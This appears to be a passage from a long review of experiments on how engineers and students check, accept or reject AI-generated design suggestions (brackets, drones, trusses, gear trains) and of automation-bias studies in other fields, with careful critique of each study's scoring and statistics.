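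Something similar happened with the real brackets. In the first experiment, participants were less likely to follow correct suggestions for the lighter but more flexible bracket when they thought it saved too little mass. In the second, they often rejected a correct suggestion of a bracket that was lighter and quicker to make but deflected more. Some participants explained that strength had to come first on an aircraft. Others looked at how the stress was distributed, which matters because a bracket that hardly bends can still crack at a sharp corner. The ranking used deflection and left out stress distribution.

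Nandy and colleagues acknowledge that low accuracy may reflect a mismatch between the participant's priorities and those built into the model, rather than poor performance. This further weakens the case that participants underused the AI's advice, because some of the suggestions they rejected were right only under the researchers' weighting of the objectives. An engineer who rejects a lighter bracket because the part holds up a jet engine may be exercising the judgement that human review is supposed to provide.

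The researchers also tested how sensitive the ranking was by treating brackets as level if they came within 1% or 5% of a layer. In the second experiment, rescoring the same choices this way raised the number of wrong suggestions from six to nine with the 1% margin and lowered it to four with the 5% margin. Agreement stayed below the model's accuracy with either margin, but, as noted earlier, that comparison is unsuitable. On the level pairs with three objectives, participants followed the suggestion more often than chance with one margin and less often than chance with the other.

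One solution is to use only pairs in which one bracket dominates the other. Anyone who wants a light, stiff bracket will then agree on the answer, but they can find it by glancing at the graph, without judging a trade-off. Another solution is to state the priorities in the brief. If the brief asks for the lightest bracket with a deflection below 7, C is right and A fails. If the limit is 12, A is right because it is lighter. One participant asked for this kind of rule. Real briefs often include one. The brief for the Goddard bracket, for example, required a natural frequency above 100 hertz. But briefs rarely settle every trade-off in advance.

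### Drones that look wrong

Ground truth is even harder to establish when the designs are whole aircraft that nobody has flown. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) asked 156 students at an American university to choose among AI-generated drones. Of these, 29 were drone pilots or hobbyists and 127 were taking an engineering design course. The students had to pick the best drone for each of three jobs, from two, eight and 16 candidates. The AI did not recommend a particular candidate, so the experiment cannot provide a miss rate. It does reproduce the task of choosing among many candidates, which generative design tools leave to their users.

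Each student considered every set of drones in three forms. One was an interactive 3D rendering. Another was a table of performance figures from a simulator with a spider plot, a chart that has one spoke for each figure. The third combined the rendering with the numbers. The table gives the share of choices that went to the drone the researchers scored as best, with the rate expected from guessing. (The published percentages correspond to 160 people rather than 156, a difference too small to matter here.)

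| Number of drones | Guessing | Rendering only | Numbers only | Rendering and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 11% | 97% | 64% |
| 8 | 13% | 1% | 48% | 30% |
| 16 | 6% | 1% | 41% | 24% |

Adding a rendering to the numbers made people less likely to choose the top-scoring drone. Xu and colleagues suggest that renderings may bias people against unfamiliar designs, or may reveal something useful that the simulator misses.

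With renderings alone, students did far worse than guessing, so they were actively avoiding the top-scoring drones. All three had an unusual layout, with at least one propeller above or below the plane of the body, and one was also lopsided. Students strongly preferred symmetrical, flat drones. Accuracy in this experiment therefore partly measures willingness to pick a strange-looking aircraft. If the best drone in one of the sets had looked conventional, the pictures might have raised accuracy.

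The pair of drones shows how much some people would give up for a familiar shape. The unusual drone could hover for 429 seconds and lift 50 kg, compared with 212 seconds and 27 kg for the conventional one, and it cost $187 less. When they had only the numbers, 155 people chose the unusual drone, but 55 of them switched to the conventional one when they also had the renderings. The form with both renderings and numbers seems to have come last, so these students had probably already seen how much better the unusual drone performed.

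These students made a serious mistake if the simulator was right, but the instructions had warned that the designs might not work in real life and told students to consider factors the AI had not simulated. One student wrote of a drone with the best statistics, "I don't think it would actually work in real life". Another thought that an odd layout might bring a unique advantage. Both were following the instructions, but the scoring could reward only trust in the simulated statistics.

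The scoring favoured the numbers-only condition. Xu and colleagues identified the best drone with a formula that measures how close each candidate comes to an ideal set of performance figures, with equal weight on hover time, maximum lift, effective lift and cost. Students in the numbers-only condition saw three of these figures and could calculate the fourth by subtracting the drone's mass from its maximum lift. They saw little that could lead them away from the formula's answer. The formula also counted lift almost twice, because the two lift figures differ only by the drone's mass.

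The score also did not match the brief very well. For one job, watching for wildfires, the brief asked for a long hover time, a fast climb, a good carrying capacity and steady flight in a crosswind. The score left out steadiness and included cost, which the brief never mentioned. A student who checked the rendering for signs that a drone would wobble in the wind was considering a real requirement, but this could only lower the student's measured accuracy.

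Some of the wrong answers look reasonable even judged by the numbers. Of the eight drones, the one with the highest score could lift 45 kg. Another could lift only 11 kg but hovered two seconds longer and cost $372 less, and 24% of people chose it when they had only the numbers. Which of the two is better depends on how much the customer needs to lift.

Xu and colleagues also changed the scoring method after collecting the data. Under their original method, the hobbyists' results for eight and 16 drones differed drastically. They recruited the 127 design students partly to find out whether the order of the problems was responsible. They then switched to the current formula, which they considered more objective, and the irregularity disappeared. They disclose all this in a footnote, and the new method may well be better. But a notable pattern in the data depended on the definition of the right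 answer, as do the accuracies in the table.

Regardless of the scoring, many people chose differently once they saw a picture beside the same numbers, and both the hobbyists and the design students moved towards conventional shapes. So how a tool presents its designs can influence which ones an engineer chooses. Someone would have to build and fly the drones to find out whether the pictures improve or worsen the choice.

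The study provides weaker evidence that having many options overwhelms people. Accuracy fell from 97% with two drones to 41% with 16, but guesses would also be right less often with more options, and the larger sets contained different drones, with alternatives closer to the best one. Xu and colleagues point out that they did not vary the number of options as a separate factor.

### Confidence and the truss experiment

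An experiment with trusses, frameworks of straight bars like those in many bridges and roofs, avoids much of this trouble. Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan (2022), in *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed data from 100 mechanical engineering students at Carnegie Mellon University and Berkeley, all of whom had taken a mechanics course. Each problem showed an unfinished truss, and the student had to choose the next change that would most increase its strength-to-weight ratio. Because the goal was a single ratio, the students knew how to trade strength against weight.

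The students first chose a change on their own, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final decision. They immediately learned whether that decision had helped or harmed the truss, and gained or lost five points. Over the first 20 problems, the AI was right 80% of the time for half of the students and 20% of the time for the other half. The two accuracy rates then swapped for ten more problems, which this analysis leaves out.

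The students' first choices show how well they performed without help, a figure the bracket study lacks. Over 20 problems, with five points won or lost on each, these choices would have earned an average of −36 points in the group with the good AI and −34 in the other, which means the students were right on about six or seven problems. Accepting every suggestion would have given them 16 right answers with the good AI and only four with the bad one. Always following the good AI would therefore have helped these students a great deal, unlike the bracket participants, who would generally have lost accuracy by always following their model.

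The students' skill had almost no relation to how often they accepted the good AI's suggestions (the correlation was −0.03), and their self-confidence did not predict acceptance either. With the bad AI, students who rated themselves lower generally accepted more suggestions. Skill again had almost no relation to acceptance, although the more skilled students finished with better scores.

These are correlations within groups of 50. They are based on a count of how often students accepted the AI's suggestion, including any times they had already chosen the same change.

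Chong and colleagues also conclude that the students were overconfident. On a scale from 0 to 1, the students' average self-rating was between 0.39 and 0.49, while Chong and colleagues convert their average scores to 0.18 and 0.17. The conversion appears to be wrong, because a score of −36 on a scale from −100 to 100 should become 0.32. The self-ratings are still higher after this correction, but they measure something different. The students rated how good they were at designing trusses, from "very bad" to "very good", and a student who answered "neutral", the midpoint, was not predicting that half of their choices would be right.

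Chong reports in *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* that, over the whole truss experiment, poor suggestions lowered the students' confidence in the AI but good ones did not raise it. The students' self-confidence fell when the AI's accuracy changed without notice, whether it improved or worsened. Engineers might react similarly when an update changes how a familiar tool behaves, but the experiment did not test this.

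The effect of confidence on each decision is less clear. Chong reports that confidence in the AI and self-confidence had opposite effects on acceptance. According to Nandy and colleagues, whose co-author Goucher-Lambert also worked on the truss experiment, students were less likely to accept a suggestion when they had less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. This is the reverse of what most people would guess, and it contrasts with the finding that students with low self-confidence accepted more from the bad AI overall. Both can be true, because the first result concerns changes from problem to problem and the second compares different students, but together they give little basis for predicting what a particular engineer will do.

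A better-known claim from the same group needs more care because it comes from an experiment with chess puzzles. In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that self-confidence, rather than confidence in the AI, determines whether people accept its suggestions. They also found that people often blamed themselves for bad results and went on relying on a poor AI. Neither the title nor the abstract mentions chess. In *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the 100 participants as fluent English speakers who knew the rules of the game. The AI suggested either the best move or the seventh best, which was always a losing choice in points.

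The truss experiment, which followed almost the same procedure as the chess experiment but with engineering students, did not reproduce the chess result. The chess result is not evidence about engineering design, though it is a reasonable hypothesis about engineers, since a junior engineer who blames themselves for a failed analysis might well defer to the software that caused it.

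## Experiments and coursework in which people complete a whole design with AI

In the experiments with brackets, drones and trusses, the researchers had already set up the problem and participants only had to choose. An engineer using a generative design tool also has to set up the problem, by entering the loads, marking the surfaces that hold the part in place and blocking off the space that bolts and spanners need. If the engineer gets any of this wrong, even a flawless tool can return an unsafe part, as in the example of the Goddard bracket analysed at 1 g.

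When researchers plant errors, they decide how many recommendations are wrong. When participants set up the problem, many of the errors are their own, so the error prevalence depends on their skill. Suppose that the solver is perfect, that an engineer makes a dangerous set-up error with probability *s*, and that an engineer who has made one fails to notice it with probability *m*. Then:

probability of an unsafe part = *s* × *m*

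An engineer who makes such an error on 40% of jobs and misses half of the errors will produce an unsafe part on 20% of jobs. But people may miss their own set-up errors more often than someone else's, because the misunderstanding that caused the error can also make the result look right. If the engineer misses 90% of the errors, 36% of jobs will produce an unsafe part.

### How a working tool produces a bad bracket

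In *Exploring Challenges and Opportunities to Support Designers in Learning to Co-create*, Gmeiner, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked seven people to design a mounting bracket for a ship's engine with Autodesk Fusion's generative design tool. They had experience with computer-aided design but had never used this tool. After a 25-minute video tutorial, they worked for half an hour while a researcher watched, then continued alone for as long as they liked, thinking aloud throughout. They could consult help files, online forums and colleagues. Each spent between 54 and 160 minutes in total on the bracket.

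Only one of the seven produced a bracket that met both the structural and shape requirements. Another bracket had the right shape but was too weak, and the other five failed on both counts. The successful designer was a 19-year-old student of architecture and mathematics with no industry experience. Two of those who failed on both counts had worked in industry for more than 30 years. Seven people are far too few to show that experience doesn't help, but decades of it evidently did not guarantee that a person could describe a bracket correctly to this software.

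Participants had the most trouble with the loads. None of the seven entered them correctly on the first attempt. One then gave up on the tool and finished the bracket by hand, and only two of the other six had the loads right by their last attempt. Half of the participants made mistakes converting the loads into the units the software required.

Several also expected that if they selected a few bolt holes and entered one load, the software would divide the load between the holes, but it applies the full load to each. One participant wondered aloud whether the software would divide 12,000 between three holes or apply it to each, and hoped it would divide it. The software would design for a total of 36,000, three times the intended load, so the bracket would be heavier than necessary but not too weak.

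Other set-up errors are more dangerous. Some participants applied the force to the same surface they had fixed in place. In the software's calculation, the fixed support then absorbs the force and the rest of the bracket carries none, so the solver removes material that the real bracket needs. As in the Goddard example, the reported factor of safety does not reveal the mistake.

One participant did become suspicious when the software reported a factor of safety of five for a bracket with a region that looked too thin to hold the weight. The participant called the figure "ridiculous", and the final bracket was indeed too weak. By the last attempt the loads were right, but the supports were still wrong. The participant had noticed a problem without finding its cause, but a study that recorded only whether people became suspicious would have counted this as successful checking.

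In a follow-up, people who had already done the task guided newcomers. Another participant noticed that the generated bracket seemed to leave no room for a bolt head, but accepted it because "this is what it gave me." The guide suggested lengthening the blocked-off region so that a bolt could always get in. One student in the spacecraft experiments also saw the evidence of a problem and deferred to the software.

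The tool also requires details that a designer may not know. One of the engineers with over 30 years' experience reached the settings for milling, did not know what size of cutting tool to specify, and clicked OK on the default values. The defaults may have been reasonable, but they were in effect AI design recommendations, and the engineer accepted them without checking.

In the other half of the study, Gmeiner and colleagues asked seven people, one of whom had also designed a bracket, to design a bicycle bottle holder made from plastic that changes shape when heated. The software included an optimiser that could suggest or make changes. Most participants could not understand its output at first, even when they had used it correctly, and many went back to adjusting the design by hand. This may be under-reliance, though nobody tested whether the optimiser's changes were better than the participants'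 own.

### Twenty designers, fifteen of them with a hidden helper

Two years later, the group used the same task to test whether support would help. Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025, *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*) recruited 20 people with mechanical engineering backgrounds who were new to the generative design tool. Most were students, and five were professionals. After a half-hour tutorial, they had up to 70 minutes to set up the problem. The solver then ran for 30 minutes and produced about 20 designs, from which each person chose three.

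Five people worked without support. The researchers told the other 15 that an AI agent would talk to them as they worked. The agent was actually a person in another location, who watched each participant's screen, listened to them think aloud and typed messages that a synthetic voice read out. This method, called a Wizard of Oz study, lets researchers try out an assistant before anyone has built it.

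Each of three groups of five participants received a different kind of support. In the first, an agent only asked questions, such as why the solver might have produced a certain shape. In the second, an agent also answered questions, made suggestions, and offered a planning document and a board for sketching the forces on the bracket. A researcher played both agents. In the third, four experts from Autodesk could help however they liked, as long as they did not directly tell the participant what to do.

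The researchers gave each bracket one point for each of five criteria: passing a structural analysis, having a correct load set-up, having a sensible mass, leaving room for the bolts and fitting the available space. They counted only the best of each person's three designs. The table shows how many people in each group met the structural criteria and how many met all five.

| Support (five people in each group) | Loads correct | Passed structural analysis | Met all five criteria | Mean score out of 5 |
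|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Questions only | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Planning, sketching and suggestions | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Autodesk experts | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3.4 |

All five people without support set the loads wrongly, and none of their brackets passed the structural analysis. Each earned one point, either for bracket size or for bolt clearance. The 15 people with support averaged 3.5 points, although four of their brackets failed the structural analysis.

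Of the 11 brackets that passed, three came from people who had set the loads wrongly. This can happen when an error, such as applying the full load to every bolt hole, makes a part stronger than it needs to be. So a strong bracket does not prove that its designer described the problem correctly, and an engineer who reuses the set-up for the next part may get one that fails.

A miss rate cannot be calculated from these numbers. If the loads were wrong, perhaps none of the 20 or so designs on offer was sound, and even a participant who compared them all carefully could only have chosen a bad one. To catch the error, the participant had to check the inputs against the brief.

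### How much five failures can prove

No passes in five attempts does not mean that unsupported designers always fail. If the true pass rate is *p*, the probability that five people in a row fail is (1 − *p*)⁵. The highest pass rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

None of the five people passed, but the true pass rate could still be as high as about 45% (a one-sided 95% bound). Adding the seven people from 2023, one of whom passed, gives one pass in 12 and lowers the bound to about 34%. This second figure is rough because the earlier group had no time limit and a different tutorial.

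Before the 2025 experiment, mechanical engineers from the researchers' university and an outside user skilled with the tool all completed the task without support, so it was possible. The failures in the experiment therefore apply to first-time users, and a design office would have to measure its regular users separately.

The difference between the groups is more certain than the pass rate. Nine of the 20 brackets failed the structural analysis, including all five made by people without support. If support made no difference, all five would fail only about 0.8% of the time. The groups were not quite alike, since all five professionals received support, but this doesn't explain the gap, because the professionals averaged 3.6 points and the other ten people with support averaged 3.5.

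The nature of the support is less clear. The guidelines for the researcher who played two of the agents listed the difficult steps of the task and included an instruction to look for mismatches between the brief and the participant's inputs. The Autodesk experts had trained other people to use the tool. In effect, the experiment compared working alone with working beside a competent reviewer who intervened before the solver ran. It is good evidence for having a second person check the set-up, but weaker evidence for using an AI assistant, which might overlook a mismatch or report one that does not exist.

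### What the helpers caught and what they made worse

The most useful messages made participants think about the real bracket rather than the software. One operator asked how the bolt clearances would affect servicing. The participant looked at the preview, realised that a socket wrench would not fit, and blocked off more space. The brief had not mentioned bolt clearance, so checking the design against the brief would not have revealed this problem. Another question, about the engine's surroundings, reminded a participant that a ship rolls, so the bracket would have to withstand sideways forces as well as the engine's weight.

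Sketching helped for a different reason. One participant drew the forces correctly on the board but entered them wrongly in the software, then corrected the inputs after the operator pointed out that the two disagreed. The drawing was useful because the participant had made it before entering the loads, so the inputs could be checked against it.

Most messages did not visibly lead participants to consider something new. In the questions-only group, the operator sent an average of about 24 messages per session, and about six of them had this effect. In the group with planning and sketching, only 16 of 196 messages did, although many others helped people operate the software.

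Some people resisted correct warnings. Two participants repeatedly failed to correct their loads even though the operator had pointed out the problem and suggested a solution. They preferred their own intuition, which was partly wrong. One of them later praised the agent's feedback on the loads in the interview, but still got the final load set-up wrong. Another participant had both fixed and loaded the same surface. When the operator asked why, the participant explained the reasoning and became more convinced of it.

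Support also led one participant to make an error. Early questions had helped the participant correct the loads. When the operator then asked what would happen if the load cases were set up incorrectly, the participant took the question as a sign of a mistake and changed a correct set-up to an incorrect one. The bracket was still one of the three that passed the structural analysis. Gmeiner and colleagues call this over-reliance and suggest that people sometimes assumed the agent knew more than they did.

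The case does not quite fit the usual definition of over-reliance, because the operator had not recommended anything and the participant read a recommendation into a neutral question. Such errors are difficult to prevent, since even an assistant that never gives a wrong answer could cause them by asking about a correct input. Asking about every input might help, because a question would then no longer suggest an error. But a few participants already found some of the questions redundant, and people may stop thinking about questions that come up every time.

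### Better drones and worse truss teams

Earlier experiments on complete designs tested whether AI improves performance. In *When faced with increasing complexity*, Song, Soria Zurita and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned students from 18 American universities to design drones with or without an AI agent, and analysed the work of 37 with the agent and 33 without. In two 20-minute sessions, the students assembled drones from batteries, motors and wings to meet five increasingly difficult sets of targets. One target in the fourth set was a drone that could carry 15 pounds for 18 miles at 10 miles per hour and cost no more than $4,000.

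The agent took the student's current drone and offered several alternatives, each chosen to do well on one measure, such as range or cost. Students with the agent produced more drones that met the second and third sets of targets. Their drones also scored higher on overall quality (range times speed times payload, divided by cost) for the first three sets, but the difference was not statistically significant for the fourth. Nobody met any of the targets in the fifth set.

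According to the logs, the students with AI devoted a significantly larger share of their actions in the second half of the experiment to evaluating and managing designs, and a smaller share to adjusting the sizes of components. This suggests more checking, but evaluating a drone meant asking the platform to calculate its range, speed, payload and cost. The researchers judged the drones by these same figures, so the calculation was correct by definition. An engineer evaluating a real design also has to check whether the calculation is right.

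The agent also drew its suggestions from the best designs in a large database. A suggestion might fail to meet a particular target, but the platform would show this immediately. The researchers planted no faulty suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many faults the students would have missed. It does show that students can benefit from good suggestions when they can test them quickly and reliably.

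Song and colleagues also cite a less favourable result from a 2021 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which teams designed trusses. *A Cautionary Tale about the Impact of AI on Human Design Teams* reported that AI can hinder teams, especially those that perform well. Strong teams might do worse because they accept suggestions inferior to their own ideas, which would be over-reliance, or because they lose time reading and discussing suggestions that they rightly reject. Since either could lower a team's score, a lower score is not evidence that the team failed to check the suggestions.

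### Choosing one gear at a time

The generative design tool returns finished parts, but AI can also recommend a design piece by piece. *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (Ataei, Matejka and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches with GearFormer, a model that builds a gear train (a chain of gears and shafts) one component at a time, much as a language model builds a sentence word by word.

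Ten people had to find the cheapest wind turbine gear train that met a required speed ratio and output position. Two were gear designers with more than ten years of industry experience, and the others had three to ten years of experience in engineering design and computer-aided design. Everyone spent ten minutes with each of two versions of an AI design tool. One version generated many complete gear trains, removed the physically impossible ones and let the user sort the rest. The other ranked possible next components and showed a percentage beside each possible placement.

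Three people found a gear train that met all the requirements with the first version, and one did so with the second. Average confidence in the designs was 3.5 out of 5 with the first version and 3.1 with the second. The researchers deliberately made the task difficult and were more interested in how people worked than in how many succeeded.

With the step-by-step version, some participants took the top suggestion each time, including one who admitted to not knowing much about gears. One of the experienced gear designers also relied on the top suggestions. When the model gave several placements equal percentages, this designer became indecisive and was surprised that the software did not show which was best. Ataei and colleagues present this as over-reliance by an expert, but they also mention that the same designer passed over a top suggestion that would have made the gear train needlessly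 complex.

These observations are evidence of automation bias rather than over-reliance, because nobody established which of the top suggestions were wrong. Some were probably poor choices for this task. The participants' goal was to find the cheapest design, but cost was not one of the requirements given to the model. It ranked components by how likely they were to come next, given the required speed ratio and the position and direction of the output. One participant rejected a top suggestion because it was too expensive.

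The other experienced gear designer was much more sceptical, with "zero confidence" that the gears could transmit the necessary torque, because the software gave no load ratings. The software did not account for torque at all, so it could not have prompted this objection. Knowing what a tool leaves out is probably one of the main things experience contributes to checking, but the two experts show that experience does not always lead to the same behaviour.

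Nobody using the version that generated complete gear trains found a suitable design in the first batch, and most participants then changed the requirements they had entered. One noticed that the designs kept extending too far in one direction, so this person entered a shorter distance than the brief required. This is a clever way to handle a consistent error, but the software rates each design against the numbers in its input boxes. After such a change, a good rating no longer means that the design meets the brief, and the user has to check it against the original requirement.

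### What students record in their coursework

Experiments last an hour or two, whereas studies of coursework can observe people doing work that matters to them for months. Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, studied 145 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney, who kept journals of their AI use over ten weeks. The course mostly covered working out requirements and designing systems rather than writing code. For each of 962 exchanges, the students recorded their prompt, the AI's response, how accurate they thought the response was, how they had checked it and how confident they were in their assessment of it. They had to complete the journals to pass but received no marks for them.

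The students rated 82% of the responses as perfect. They found minor flaws in 167 and major errors in five, and they had to describe what they did about each of these 172. Shakiba and Chaffey classified the problems that prompted the students to intervene. In 128 cases (74%) the response did not suit the task, for example because it was too general, too complicated or outside the scope of the project. In 29 cases (17%) the student thought something was incorrect. Eleven of these cases involved both kinds of problem. In another 26, the researchers could not identify a specific fault from the student's account.

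These students were therefore checking whether the AI's responses were useful as well as whether they were true. One student, who was designing the workflow for a medical device, found the AI's response too generic and gave the AI more detail about the device. A generic response may contain no errors and still be useless. A study that planted only factual errors would not test this part of checking.

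But the journals record only the problems that students noticed. If the AI gave 100 unsuitable responses and 100 incorrect ones, and students noticed 80 of the unsuitable ones but only 20 of the incorrect ones, their journals would contain four times as many complaints about suitability as about correctness, even though both problems were equally common. The ratio in the actual journals was about 4.4 to one. Such a difference in noticing is quite plausible, because students know what their own project needs, while a first-year student may not know enough to recognise a technical mistake.

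Shakiba and Chaffey did not independently assess whether the responses were correct, so the 82% rated perfect might reflect excellent AI, poor checking or a mixture of the two. The form may also have influenced the ratings, since a student who chose "perfect" did not have to describe an intervention. Some students may have adapted a response to their project and still rated it perfect, and the journal would not show the change.

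In the 149 interventions that the researchers could classify, students edited the AI's output in 51%, changed their prompt in 28%, asked for clarification in 13% and rejected the output in 7%. Students brought in outside material, such as documentation, in only eight of the 172 interventions, and diagnosed a specific error in only 12. Most of these students seem to have compared the output with their own idea of what they needed, which can reveal a poor fit but not a mistake that the student shares with the AI.

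The students were also less confident in their assessment when they had found a minor flaw than when they rated the response perfect. The difference for the same student was about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but only 25 students had used both ratings. If some of the responses rated perfect were wrong, the students were generally more confident about those than about the ones in which they had found a flaw.

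Engineering mechanics is closer to the bracket task because students have to work out forces and supports. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026) surveyed students in a required course at Boston University at the start and end of the spring 2026 semester. They asked how the students used AI and verified its answers, then linked the responses to course results. In one of the three class sections, the instructor also gave nine short demonstrations of how to delegate work to AI and evaluate its output.

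Geng and colleagues call their results preliminary and do not claim that the demonstrations caused any differences. Students chose their own sections, and the instructor who gave the demonstrations also led the research. Only 105 of the 196 students agreed to take part, and the data exclude anyone who dropped the course. The evidence of checking comes from students' own reports, which have the weaknesses seen in the spacecraft experiments. A student who reports verifying an answer may have redrawn the forces and solved the problem again, or asked the same chatbot whether it was sure.

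Students may also have less reason to check than before. Geng and colleagues cite an earlier study of a similar course, in which students used a textbook chatbot based on a much older model. Those who pasted in whole problems often found the answers unreliable and began to ask about methods instead. In the spacecraft experiments, too, people checked more after they had seen the aid fail. Students who use more accurate tools see fewer failures, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

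The Boston course allows AI for homework but bans it in quizzes and exams. These measure what students can do without AI, and they don't depend on what students notice or report. A student who can't solve a problem alone has little to check the AI's answer against. Geng and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better in practice but worse in a later exam without it. A version of GPT-4 designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm.

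In the other test, which is physical, teams of three students measure how acrylic bars buckle, then design, analyse, build and load a truss. They may use AI for this project. If the truss breaks well below the load the team predicted, something was wrong, even if nobody on the team had noticed. If researchers also recorded which calculations came from AI, they could trace some of these failures to AI recommendations that the students had wrongly accepted.

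## Experiments outside engineering: what makes people check more or less

When a student accepts a weak bracket that software recommended, the cause could be haste, inexperience or the effort of proving the software wrong. Most of the engineering experiments are too small to separate these causes. Larger experiments in other fields vary one possible cause at a time, with participants who label data, read X-rays or fly simulated aircraft. These participants don't design anything, so each result applies to design engineers only under certain conditions.

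### When rejecting the advice means more work

An engineer can accept a generated bracket with one click, but rejecting it may mean explaining why, running the tool again or designing the part by hand. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a much milder version of this imbalance on 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, which the worker marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted the errors. About half of the workers, chosen at random, also had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect.

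These workers marked fewer figures as incorrect. They accepted more of the wrong ones, as people would if they wanted to avoid the typing, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Overall they were correct 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the other workers. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics. Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to save effort as weak.

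Accuracy can hide a higher miss rate because the two kinds of mistake offset each other. The researchers scored seven of the tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a right one. If the miss rate rises by *m* percentage points and needless rejections fall by *r* points, then:

change in accuracy = (3*r* − 4*m*) / 7

Accuracy rose by about two points even though the miss rate also rose, so the rate of needless rejections must have fallen by roughly five points or more. In a design office where 95 of every 100 brackets are sound, the change in accuracy would be 0.95*r* − 0.05*m*, where *r* is the fall in the rate of needless rejections and *m* is the rise in the miss rate. A two-point fall in needless rejections would then offset a 38-point rise in the miss rate, so the office's overall accuracy would stay the same while it released far more of its faulty brackets.

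The result is most relevant to engineers who have to repair whatever they reject. Many reviewers instead send a design back to the person who produced it, which resembles Beck and colleagues' proposed remedy of having one group judge the suggestions and another correct them. These reviewers can still be reluctant to reject a design if doing so delays the project. The effect might be larger in engineering, since redesigning a part takes much longer than copying a number from a table, but the experiment did not vary the amount of work.

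Finding an error takes effort too. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, review 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in total. One is a 2023 hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, and BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes its set-up. The 93 participants saw a dashboard with a suitability score for each candidate and could open more detailed pages to check it. They checked less when the dashboard condensed the information heavily, although their decisions were no worse. Engineering software condenses information in a similar way when it reduces a stress analysis to a single factor of safety. That would do harm if it hid something important, such as a wrong load.

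### Busy people and short deadlines

In the simulated flights reported in *Automation*, 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They knew that the gauges and the map were always right, and a glance at them would have exposed the error.

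When asked, these students showed less trust in the aid than it deserved, estimating that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. They still followed it, perhaps because the joystick task took most of their attention. But every student had that task, so the experiment cannot show that a lighter workload would have helped. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* does link complacency to competing tasks.

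Romeo and Conti report more direct tests of time pressure. Cao and colleagues (2023) limited how long people could study a problem before seeing the AI's answer and how long they then had to decide. People relied more on the AI's answer when they had less time to decide, while more time to study the problem first encouraged them to trust their own judgement. In spatial reasoning tasks, however, people resisted the advice better even when rushed. A high workload does not always stop people from checking. Sato and colleagues (2020) found that operators under a high load still monitored a warning system effectively when it was only 70% reliable.

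A gauge in the flight experiment returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did nothing. A design engineer rarely has to react that fast and can usually return to a file later. These results would apply only if a deadline reduced the time an engineer spent on each recommendation, as it might for someone who reviews 20 parts in an afternoon. The result on spatial reasoning suggests that such an engineer might still question an odd shape but accept a stress figure without question, though Cao and colleagues did not test engineers.

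### Having to answer for the result

The engineer of record's signature is meant to make one person answerable for the design. Two experiments, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) and Shah and Bliss (2017), suggest that this can help, since people made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to account for their performance (both cited in Wilkins, 2019, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*).

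The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots who already used cockpit automation fly an airline-style simulator. Making some of the pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance.

The pilots differed instead in how accountable they felt, which the researchers examined only after the experiment. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and fly carefully, so this does not show that feeling accountable makes pilots more careful.

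Other forms of pressure also failed. In the hiring experiment, emphasizing people's responsibility did not significantly increase their checking, but telling them that the AI's advice might contain errors did. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a bonus of £0.75, on top of a £1.95 fee, for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. The workers may have thought the bonus too small or too hard to win, or they may already have been doing their best.

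Wilkins's own experiment shows how hard it is to test accountability fairly. Half of the 40 participants expected an interview after playing a simulation game with an automated partner, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups played differently, but that may be because the second group took the game less seriously. Wilkins also points out that most accountability experiments are short and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

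Accountability might even discourage an engineer from overruling the software. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who know about it and follow the system anyway. It associates the first group with negligence and the second with excessive deference. Fear of blame could well make a negligent engineer look at the evidence, but it may also make an engineer feel safer following approved software than overruling it and turning out to be wrong.

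A signature would therefore have to make engineers feel answerable while they are checking, even though any failure may be years away. It would also have to add to the responsibility they already feel.

### What expertise helps people catch

Beck and colleagues planted several kinds of error, and workers caught some kinds far more often than others. They caught 82% of the figures with a simple slip, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when they had to apply the definitions in the instructions to see the error. On another table, the AI's figure was right, but workers had to know two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity to recognise this, and only 21% judged it correctly.

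The workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones. With more time, they might have caught the swapped digits, but they probably would not have learned the accounting rules. Similarly, an engineer who has never designed for metal printing could study a drawing for an hour without seeing that a printer cannot hold the tolerance.

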